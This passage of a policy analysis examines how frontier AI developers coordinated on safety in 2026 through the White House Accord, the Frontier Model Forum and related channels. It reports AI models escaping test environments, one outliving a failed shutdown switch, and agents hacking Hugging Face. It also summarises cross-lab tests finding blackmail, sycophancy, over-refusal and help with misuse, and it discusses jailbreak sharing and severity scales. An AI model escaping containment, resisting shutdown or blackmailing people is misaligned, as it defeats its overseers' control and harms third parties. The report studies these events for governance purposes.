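The Accord came together quickly and in public. Fladgate reports that in September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. On 20 September an automatic shutdown switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns. Fladgate writes that the cancellation prompted Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, to call the heads of the leading laboratories to the White House.

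The cancellation probably explains the timing of the meeting better than it explains the Accord's contents. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September and the companies signed the next day, so either officials already had a draft or the text was general enough to write overnight.

Every company sent someone with the authority to commit it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Elon Musk for SpaceX, which now owns xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the text's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as a pact between the chief executives and the President. That description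 does not show whether the six companies also negotiated the wording with each other.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary text covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It asks each company to set up four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
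2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An external auditor that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members that reviews whether the company is keeping to the Accord.

The design resembles large companies' safeguards against accounting errors, in which managers, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee each check the layer below. In accounting, however, the law defines a correct set of accounts and punishes directors who sign false ones. The AI companies accepted the same structure before anyone had defined a passing result. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, which would have made it much more urgent to define one.

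The signatories also promised to "meet regularly". Within a week Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience supervising a self-regulatory body in finance. The task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

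The first publicly reported meeting between the task force and all six signatories took place on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. The companies may have met before then without announcing it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the two sides set official deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding accord". Each company is to hire auditors, form its internal team and announce a timetable for its controls by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

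The deadline for the board committees was softer. In the White House statement quoted by CNA, a company "will aim to have" its committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. That date is a target, so a company that missed it would hardly be breaking a commitment.

Companies have to choose their auditors a month before they settle the standards that the auditors will check. Semafor also reported, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home, that officials and companies had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, beyond including cybersecurity and biological security. An auditor who signs a contract in December therefore cannot know exactly what the job will cover, and a company could use that uncertainty to agree to a narrow audit. SAFA's plan to accredit auditors would help, but companies will have chosen theirs before SAFA has accredited any.

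According to TNOnline's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026), a Brazilian account of the White House statement, the signatories agreed to coordinate their work through the FMF and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. The decision to use the FMF drew less attention, but it was the most useful one for talks between companies. Until then, the Accord had tied each company to the White House without giving the companies a formal channel for dealing with each other. The FMF has staff, experience and an agreement on sharing information, so the companies did not have to build a secretariat for the Accord.

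The signatories could have waited for SAFA instead, since developing audit standards is close to its planned work. But only three of the six are planning SAFA, and two of the others are led by the men who had opposed a government regulator that summer. Meta already belonged to the FMF. Nvidia and SpaceX did not help found either body, and the account of the meeting does not cover how they will take part. If the FMF writes audit standards and the signatories adopt them, SAFA will lose part of its purpose before its launch.

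The meeting also produced a joint message about encryption. Recent discoveries by AI companies had raised doubts about some widely used encryption methods, and the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Accord's four layers don't cover encryption, so within nine weeks officials and companies were already using the channel for other pressing matters.

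### Whether a channel needs a government

A government had some part in the formation of all three channels, although the part varied. In 2023 the White House obtained a promise to create or join a forum, and four companies decided what it would be. For the Accord, the President chose the guests and the date. The government's part in SAFA is less certain because it depends on a reported message from the White House. If officials told the three companies to agree among themselves, SAFA belongs with the other two. If the message was vaguer than The Information's sources remember, or came after the talks had begun, SAFA would be the best evidence that rivals will set up a demanding body on their own initiative. The companies have no obvious reason to correct the report if it is wrong, because a White House request makes their talks look less like a conspiracy.

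The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described negotiations "in the shadow of hierarchy", in which private parties reach an agreement partly because they expect a government to impose something worse if they fail. In 2023 that threat came from the Biden administration, which was preparing an executive order, and the European Union, which was negotiating its AI Act. In 2026 the American threat was weaker, since Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes, but some of the pressure came from foreign governments. On 22 September, two days before the details of SAFA emerged, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan recounts. OpenAI and Google would have to comply with foreign rules wherever they wanted to sell, so a common American standard could also give them a bargaining position abroad.

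Companies do set up channels without government pressure when cooperating requires them to give up little. In July 2024, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies launched the Coalition for Secure AI, which writes shared guidance on protecting AI systems from attackers. No government appears to have demanded it. After Trump repealed Biden's order on AI risks in January 2025, the US government put less pressure on companies to adopt safety measures. That year the FMF's members nevertheless signed their agreement on sharing information, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models.

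These examples suggest that developers need no prompting to share defences against hackers or to take part in a limited experiment with one rival. None of them exposed a company to a common auditor, a public grade or a delayed release. SAFA and the Accord would introduce a common auditor, and both have had the White House's attention. The evidence is thin, because there are only three cases (the FMF and the two arrangements of 2026) and governments have paid close attention to AI for most of the period. But it fits the reasoning about collective action, since a company can share a defence at no loss to itself, while it gives something up by accepting an audit that its rivals avoid.

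A convener does not need the power to regulate. King Charles cannot make rules for AI companies, yet executives of six firms came to Buckingham Palace in December to launch his Dumfries House Principles. Under one of them, developers and those who deploy AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The companies could accept this without changing anything, since nobody has said what share is proportionate. The King could set a date, provide a venue and give the executives a reason to be polite, which was enough for a statement of principles. The task force also set deadlines, and the companies had reason to expect that missing them would annoy a government that can investigate them, restrict their exports and cancel their contracts.

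### What an incident or a warning adds

The FMF was founded after many warnings about AI but no major accident. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. In May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The companies responded with a forum whose very broad scope included both safety research and cancer detection. Its founders promised to exchange information about risks, but they had few shared experiences to draw on.

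The texts of 2026 are narrower because companies had accidents to learn from. SAFA's planners want rules on reporting incidents. In the December statement, the task force and the signatories described controls meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. The accidents also made it harder for any company to treat the problem as one that only its rivals had. By the end of September, four of the six signatories had confirmed that they failed to contain a model.

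The President's invitation may explain better than the accidents why companies that had stayed outside signed the Accord. In September Zuckerberg was still arguing that laboratories already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace, and two weeks later he signed. Meta had confirmed a containment failure of its own by then, so either the accident or the invitation could account for his signature. Huang called the warnings about AI "irresponsible" on 14 September, but he signed too. Fladgate's list of companies with containment failures does not include Nvidia, so the invitation is the likelier reason. An accident may give companies something specific to agree on, while a powerful host can persuade reluctant companies to take part.

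The SAFA talks were already under way when Amodei published his essay, but the essay made them public, and OpenAI confirmed them three days later. The publicity helped the companies present their work as an answer to a public worry, and it made backing out more embarrassing. It also attracted opponents before the companies had a text to defend. Aidan Gomez of Cohere was writing about a cartel within a day, and the subscribers sued within a week. If their case goes ahead, the notes that delegates took in August, when they could still assume that nobody outside was interested, may become evidence.

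## What the developers have exchanged

Setting up a channel commits a company to little, because it can attend every meeting and hand over nothing that it would miss. What the companies have given each other, and what it cost them, is better evidence that the channels matter. Rival developers could exchange four kinds of information, ranked here from cheapest to most expensive for the giver:

1. Published papers cost staff time. The company has already decided that everyone, including its rivals, may read them.
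2. Threat data describes who is attacking a model and how. It exposes a weakness, but rivals often face the same attackers and can return the favour.
3. Unreleased test results, including accidents during tests, reveal faults before the company has decided what to tell customers, investors and regulators.
4. Capability forecasts tell rivals what a company expects its next models to do, and when. They come close to the strategic plans that antitrust lawyers tell companies to keep to themselves, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model such knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

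### Published papers

Much of the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) visible output is of the kind that is easiest for developers to share. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists the dangers that developers increasingly agree their safety frameworks should cover: help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour by the AI itself. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), also from the FMF, notes that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that companies can find it hard to set and test thresholds for them.

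One advantage of papers like these over private exchanges is that developers outside the FMF can use them. The papers are weak evidence of how much the members trust each other, because each company could have published the same material alone.

### The information-sharing agreement

The FMF's members took a more demanding step in March 2025, when they signed an agreement to share sensitive information in confidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to determine what they could share and what legal protection they needed. In the meantime, it had tried something simpler, helping to notify researchers at the other members about material that companies were publishing anyway. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks (repeatable ways of getting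 round a model's safeguards), and OpenAI had published reports on threats it had detected.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt the model, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and how to recognise their methods.
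- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

During the pilot, only the six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) may receive this information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all concerned with safety or security. For example, a member may use a rival's information to detect threats, design tests, strengthen safeguards or prepare for incidents. It may also create training data that corrects a known safety fault, but it may not use the information to build a more capable product.

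That restriction is easier to apply to threat data than to capabilities. A company can store a rival's collection of jailbreaks where only its security staff can open it. But if its researchers learn that a rival's unreleased model can find software flaws that no other model can, they will still know this when they plan their next training run. Members therefore have more reason to withhold information about capabilities than about the other two subjects.

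The agreement is voluntary, and neither its text nor any penalty for misusing information is public. The FMF argues that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will share less if they fear fines, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore warns against rules that would require companies to report to a regulator because they take part in a sharing forum. This is sensible for near misses, which companies might otherwise never mention, but it could also leave a regulator unaware of a danger that six companies already know about.

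The best account of how members have used the agreement is *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a short document from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) dated February 2026. By then, members had shared information ranging "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols", which the FMF said had helped them make their models safer. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on questions about biology and hacking that could serve either good or harmful purposes. It did not say how many exchanges had taken place or give an example of one company fixing a fault because another had warned it.

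The examples also all concern flaws or remedies. The FMF wrote that members had shared "the covered information", which would include capabilities of concern, but it described no case of members sharing them. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the private channel carries information on capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats, but he gave no example either (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

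### Copying by Chinese companies

The best-documented use of the channel in 2026 concerned a commercial threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect Chinese companies' attempts to copy their models by distillation. Bloomberg called the collaboration rare.

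A company that shares the accounts and patterns of questions it has caught also reveals how often copiers get through and how well it can spot them. But it has good reason to share, because a copier blocked by one company can move to another, and copies made from any leading American developer's model may take customers from all of them.

There is also a safety argument for the exchange. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so anyone can misuse a distilled model once its developer releases it openly. The exchange shows that these companies can cooperate against an outside competitor. Because it serves their commercial interests as well as safety, it is much weaker evidence that they would accept limits on themselves.

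Even this cooperation seems to have been narrow. Bloomberg's sources described efforts to detect copying, and Meserole has testified that members had not discussed countermeasures. In his written testimony in June, he asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

### A jailbreak that went to the government

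The FMF's first example of information its members might share is jailbreaks. Researchers at Amazon, a member, found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5 in the week that Anthropic, another member, released it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). The discovery led the Commerce Department to impose export controls in June 2026, which made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models.

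According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, a person close to the White House told Semafor that Amazon had flagged the flaw to the government and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration about it. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to prefer a quiet solution.

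If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, somebody must have told the company about it before the restrictions. Amazon might have done so through the FMF, then gone to officials when Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Or Amazon might have gone to officials first, and they might have told Anthropic. The published accounts do not show which happened. In the first case, the FMF carried the warning but could not resolve the dispute. In the second, Amazon had a serious finding and did not rely on the FMF to share it, although it was a member.

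The episode also exposed a practical problem, which is that companies and officials had no agreed way of saying how bad a jailbreak was. When Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 a few weeks later, it published a draft severity scale. It had been working on the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted organisations advanced AI for cyber defence. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

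- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort and skill do they need to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can they find it?

The scores add up to a level between 0 and 4. The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious at the time. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

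Later in the year the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a shared version with four similar categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum probably built on Anthropic's draft, although Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked security experts across the member companies for the work. Executives from five members endorsed the framework in the announcement, which contains no statement from Meta.

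A common scale could make private warnings easier, because one company could tell another that it had found a level 3 jailbreak before deciding whether to hand over the method. This only works if both companies would give the same jailbreak the same rating. The FMF plans to test whether different assessors' ratings agree, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Anthropic gave up little by sharing the scale and may benefit from it, since officials who use the scale will have a reason to treat minor flaws in its models as minor.

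### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from testing each other

The most resource-intensive exchange on the public record is the 2025 cross-evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on the market.

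Each company used the other's API, the interface through which programmers pay to use a model. Each also relaxed some of the filters that sit outside its models, because they would have blocked the tests. The companies showed each other their results before publication to reduce the chance of misunderstandings, and both published on 27 August.

OpenAI could read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4 wrote while working out its answers, and quotes from it in its report. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it had to leave out any test that relied on that reasoning.

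Anthropic's largest test used a version of Claude to play users in simulated conversations, while another instance of Claude scored the answers, usually without knowing which model had given them. Each score averaged about 1,000 shorter conversations and 250 longer ones. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", but they saw worrying behaviour in all of them:

- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. When a simulated user asked how to make a bomb or plan a terrorist attack, a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 showed some of the same faults but resisted more.
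- Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.
- o3 was as well behaved as Anthropic's best models on most tests, or better. However, it refused harmless requests in about 4% of the conversations, which were deliberately extreme, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.
- In a scenario that tempted models to use blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two, so their figures are not comparable with those for other models.

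OpenAI ran different tests. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on a test of whether they would protect a secret password, but the Claude models were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, answered more often and made more things up. In tests of scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 performed best.

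Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models better. Anthropic, for example, ran some tests in a text format it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6% of those conversations. The unfamiliar format almost certainly caused these errors, and an OpenAI engineer could probably have pointed this out in a few minutes.

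Each company published tests in which the other's models beat its own. This makes the results more credible, because a company choosing tests mainly to embarrass a competitor would probably have left those out.

The companies drew different lessons. For OpenAI, the exercise mostly confirmed that it was already working on the right problems, although it valued Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. It found the tests fairly easy to run, thought standard tools would make "future iterations" easier still, and called on laboratories to keep holding each other accountable. Bowman and colleagues said OpenAI's results had revealed limitations in Claude and helped them improve their own tests. But they also said the work had required a "substantial logistical investment", and they expected such exercises to remain a small part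 of Anthropic's safety work. They thought companies could help more developers by publishing their tests.

The exercise exposed both companies to criticism. OpenAI let a direct competitor report publicly that GPT-4.1 had given detailed instructions for weaponising a biological agent, after OpenAI had relaxed the filters. The choice of models limited the harm, because both companies had newer ones. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, and Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.1. Each company could answer criticism by pointing to its newer model, as both did in their reports. Testing a model still in development would have exposed them to more criticism, but it would have been more useful because the owner could have fixed the faults before release.

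### Whether OpenAI warned its rivals in July 2026

Companies have the most reason to stay silent about their own accidents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Other developers had an interest in the details because they run similar tests.

OpenAI had little time to give rivals an early private warning. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI did not publicly say the agents were its own until 21 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a conflicting Reuters report, in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI had no idea what had happened until the attack was over. It reportedly found out from Hugging Face's post. If those sources are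 right, a private warning could have reached rivals at most five days before OpenAI's public announcement.

OpenAI said it was working with Hugging Face and had told the maker of Artifactory about the previously unknown flaw in that software that let the agents reach the internet. It was also contacting the owners of other online services on which the agents had used accounts without permission. Telling the software maker would help rivals indirectly, because a repair protects every customer. OpenAI's announcement and its July updates mention neither competing developers nor the FMF.

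Three days after the announcement, some people in the industry were still publicly asking for basic facts. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript to find out whether the agent in charge had known that its subagents were hacking. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said that the whole industry had to prepare for more such attacks. Neither company belongs to the FMF, so these statements are not evidence of what its members knew.

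OpenAI and two outside research organisations gave a fuller account in technical reports published on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), 36 days after OpenAI had accepted responsibility. A confidential briefing would have been most valuable during those weeks, because other developers could have used it to check their own test environments for the same weaknesses.

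The public record does not show whether OpenAI gave its competitors such a briefing. The FMF agreement would have allowed one, since it covers both cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and its confidentiality would have kept the briefing out of the news. However, the FMF's May paper assigns incident response to the developer, the affected parties, hired specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies, and does not include rival developers. A member that followed this guidance could have dealt with the emergency without telling the others and shared the lessons later.

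Testimony from another member would help settle the question. If Google or Anthropic said it had changed its test environments in July because of what OpenAI told it privately, the channel would have worked in a difficult case. If the other members said they had learned everything from OpenAI's website, it would be difficult to argue that the agreement had worked when it was most needed.

### Capability forecasts

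The public accounts of the FMF's channel contain no example of one developer telling another what it expected its next model to do. Meserole discussed a forecast in his testimony, but it came from outside researchers using public data. In early 2025 they predicted that the best score on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% in early 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for its Mythos model. Meserole cited these figures to show that the latest hacking abilities should not have surprised policymakers.

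If outsiders can forecast progress reasonably well from public scores, developers may not need to disclose their plans to have a rough idea of where their rivals are heading. Public scores are less useful for judging an unreleased model or predicting whether a company will speed up or slow down, and an agreement on pace would depend on that information. Companies that promised to stop at a certain capability would need to know when a rival was close to it, or trust an evaluator who did. Amodei's plan to pace development would need exchanges of this kind more than any other, but they are the least documented.

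### Evidence that would show whether the FMF matters

The FMF's existence proves little by itself. Some industry bodies are mainly publicity, while others, such as the nuclear operators' institute, can change how their members behave. To judge which kind the FMF is, an outsider would want to know its staff size and spending, who sits on its board, and who can dismiss its director. It would also help to know how many employees of the member companies do FMF work as part of their jobs, and what its workshops have changed.

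Meserole answered few of these questions in June. He mentioned that the FMF has a policy against lobbying, but he gave no figures for staff or running costs. Those should be possible to find, because the FMF is registered as a business association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. Such organisations must file an annual return, open to the public, that shows their income, spending, number of employees and senior staff pay.

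Recorded exchanges would be much better evidence than money and staff, which would show that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has the means to run a channel but could also go toward more papers. *FMF Information Sharing*, the forum's standing page on the agreement, lists three public statements, from March 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, and none of them includes a count of exchanges.

The FMF could publish figures without exposing anyone's secrets. Each year it could report how many warnings members had sent in each of the three categories, how many of the six companies had sent at least one, how many warnings had led to a repair and how long the repairs took. It could also describe an old case once every member had fixed the flaw. There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA receives confidential safety reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, removes identifying details and makes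 reports available in a public database.

Such figures would also show whether the exchange was mutual. If two companies had sent a hundred warnings to four that sent none, that would suggest most members were taking more than they gave. A few warnings about capabilities of concern would be stronger evidence of trust than many about jailbreaks, because companies have more to lose by disclosing such capabilities.

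## Which companies take part and which are left out

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose members can send each other confidential warnings, has six members, and six companies signed the White House Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both groups. Amazon and Microsoft belong only to the FMF, while Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed only the Accord. Warnings sent under the FMF's agreement therefore do not go to Nvidia or SpaceX, although both have promised the President better controls.

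The table shows each company's position in the main channels and the date of the evidence. The entries for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) describe a plan because the body has not launched.

| Company | FMF | SAFA | White House Accord | Cross-border talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder, July 2023 | Planner, September 2026 | Signed, September 2026 | Geneva talks, 2023; Paris Call, November 2026 |
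| Google | Founder, July 2023 | Planner, September 2026 | Signed, September 2026 | Absent from Geneva, 2023; did not sign Paris Call, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Founder, July 2023 | Planner, September 2026 | Signed, September 2026 | Geneva talks, 2023; Paris Call, November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Founder, July 2023 | Not a planner, September 2026 | Did not sign, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
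| Amazon | Member since 2024 | Not a planner, September 2026 | Did not sign, September 2026 | Did not sign Paris Call, November 2026 |
| Meta | Member since 2024 | Reportedly outside first evaluations, September 2026 | Signed, September 2026 | Did not sign Paris Call, November 2026 |
| xAI | Not a member, May 2026 | Not a planner, September 2026 | Signed through SpaceX, September 2026 | Did not sign Paris Call, November 2026 |
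| Nvidia | Not a member, May 2026 | Not a planner, September 2026 | Signed, September 2026 | Did not sign Paris Call, November 2026 |
| Mistral | Not a member, May 2026 | Not a planner, September 2026 | Did not sign, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
| Cohere | Not a member, May 2026 | Not a planner, September 2026 | Did not sign, September 2026 | Geneva talks, 2023; Paris Call, November 2026 |
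| Leading Chinese developers | No members, May 2026 | No planners, September 2026 | None signed, September 2026 | Zhipu at a Beijing dialogue, March 2024; none signed Paris Call, November 2026 |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in all three American channels. A company's absence does not prove that it refused to take part. Trump chose the guests for the Accord, so Microsoft and Amazon may not have been invited.

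### Why Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation in the summer of 2026, when the White House was considering an AI regulator. Zuckerberg also rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta wants each company to be responsible for its own products, without a public or private body governing them all.

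The Accord is compatible with that view because no rival judges a signatory's work. Meta's membership of the FMF is also compatible, because members share information without assessing each other. SAFA's common standards, however, would give Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influence over whether Meta's precautions were good enough.

The signatories plan to agree on minimum standards by 31 January 2027, with the FMF coordinating the work. This will put more pressure on Zuckerberg's position. If Meta accepts a standard that its competitors helped to write, it will move closer to the coordination he rejected.

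Nvidia's interest differs from that of the other companies in the table because it sells chips to most of them and earns more when they train larger models. A limit on training would reduce its sales, but the Accord contains no such limit. xAI's public statements are a poor guide to what it does. Elon Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's essay on pacing within hours, yet xAI is not among SAFA's reported planners.

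### Who would be outside SAFA's first evaluations

SAFA's planners do not expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of open-weight models in the first round, according to 李's account of The Information's report. "Frontier model" is still vague, and SAFA would write the standards and benchmarks for determining which models need evaluation. A developer left out at first could come under its rules later if its models became capable enough. The planners had not decided who could become a member.

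This arrangement would save Meta the cost of the first tests, but it might also leave Meta without a vote on standards that could later apply to it. The companies that set the threshold could influence when those standards began to apply to Meta. 李 reports worries within the industry that open-model developers in particular would find it hard to help write the standards.

Qualified testers are scarce, so it makes sense to test the leaders first if most open models are well below the threshold. But open-weight models need more care before release than models that a company hosts, because the company cannot correct or withdraw copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Leaving out Meta is also questionable on safety grounds, since it confirmed in September that one of its models had escaped a test environment.

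### The wider membership of the Paris Call

Several companies missing from the American channels signed the Paris Call in November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Some are not frontier developers, such as Synthesia, which makes video-generation software. But Mistral and Black Forest Labs release open-weight models and Hugging Face distributes them, so the signatories include a part of the industry that SAFA might leave out. Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it four months earlier.

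Cohere's signature is more surprising, because its co-founder Aidan Gomez had objected in September to a few companies writing the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. Much of that objection does not apply to the Paris Call, because six governments signed it, anyone may still endorse it, and its promises concern disclosure and testing, not the pace of development.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that executives of seven companies attended the meeting, in person or by video. Ten companies signed the text, so at least three did so without an executive attending. Their signatures are evidence that they support the text, but not that they negotiated it. A government's attendance does not necessarily indicate support either, since the US Treasury secretary attended but the United States did not sign.

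Companies outside the group might still benefit from the signatories' promise to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Google, Meta or a Chinese developer could compare its own test results with theirs without joining the group. However, nothing would force a company to put an embarrassing result in the repository. The French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reports.

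### The Geneva meetings of 2023

No Chinese developer belongs to the FMF or signed the Accord or the Paris Call. Nevertheless, the Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had sent scientists and policy staff to two confidential meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva, in July and October 2023. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled*, an automatically generated summary of that report, describes the Chinese participants as representatives of Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions.

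The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that mediates conflicts, convened the meetings. The participants discussed the risks of AI and the need to invest more in safety research. Officials in the White House, Britain and China reportedly knew about the talks but did not run them.

People involved told the Financial Times that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind was briefed on the discussions but did not attend. The meetings therefore connected American and Canadian developers with Chinese experts rather than Chinese competitors.

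By the four-part test, the Geneva talks were only partly virtual diplomacy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere were rivals and met twice, but nothing published shows that their staff could commit their companies or that they exchanged anything more valuable than opinions. The talks may still have been useful to the companies, since a meeting about China gave them a reason to compare their own worries.

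### Scientists' dialogues and mixed meetings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings for Chinese and Western scientists, began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Most participants are academics, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Later meetings took place in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. The Beijing meeting produced a list of red lines, such as a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

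Chinese developers took part in the Beijing meeting. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the statement, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host the meeting. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes the academy as a quasi-government organisation and one of the leading developers of frontier models. A list of companies can therefore understate Chinese participation, because some advanced work is done at bodies that Western readers would call research institutes.

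Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has kept up some contact with Western campaigns. Its founder, Jie Tang, who is also a professor at Tsinghua, is listed among the *Individual Signatories* of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on limits for AI. Zhipu itself joined the Seoul commitments in 2024 (ETCentric, *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*), and more Chinese companies had joined by February 2025 (MLex, 2025). A company can make these commitments to governments without speaking to the other signatories.

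Other organisers run Track 1.5 meetings. AI Safety Connect, for example, holds events alongside international AI summits, when diplomats, researchers and company staff are already in the same city. Events like these give companies a cheap way to meet, although one with many guests is a poor place to disclose a fault in an unreleased model. AI Safety Connect also signed the Paris Call as a civil society organisation, together with LawZero, SaferAI and the French institute Ifri.

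American developers have become more suspicious of Chinese ones. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to help each other detect Chinese companies that were copying their models. A Chinese developer invited to a safety dialogue with those three would have reason to wonder which of its remarks they would share for that purpose.

### What the US–China government dialogue leaves to companies

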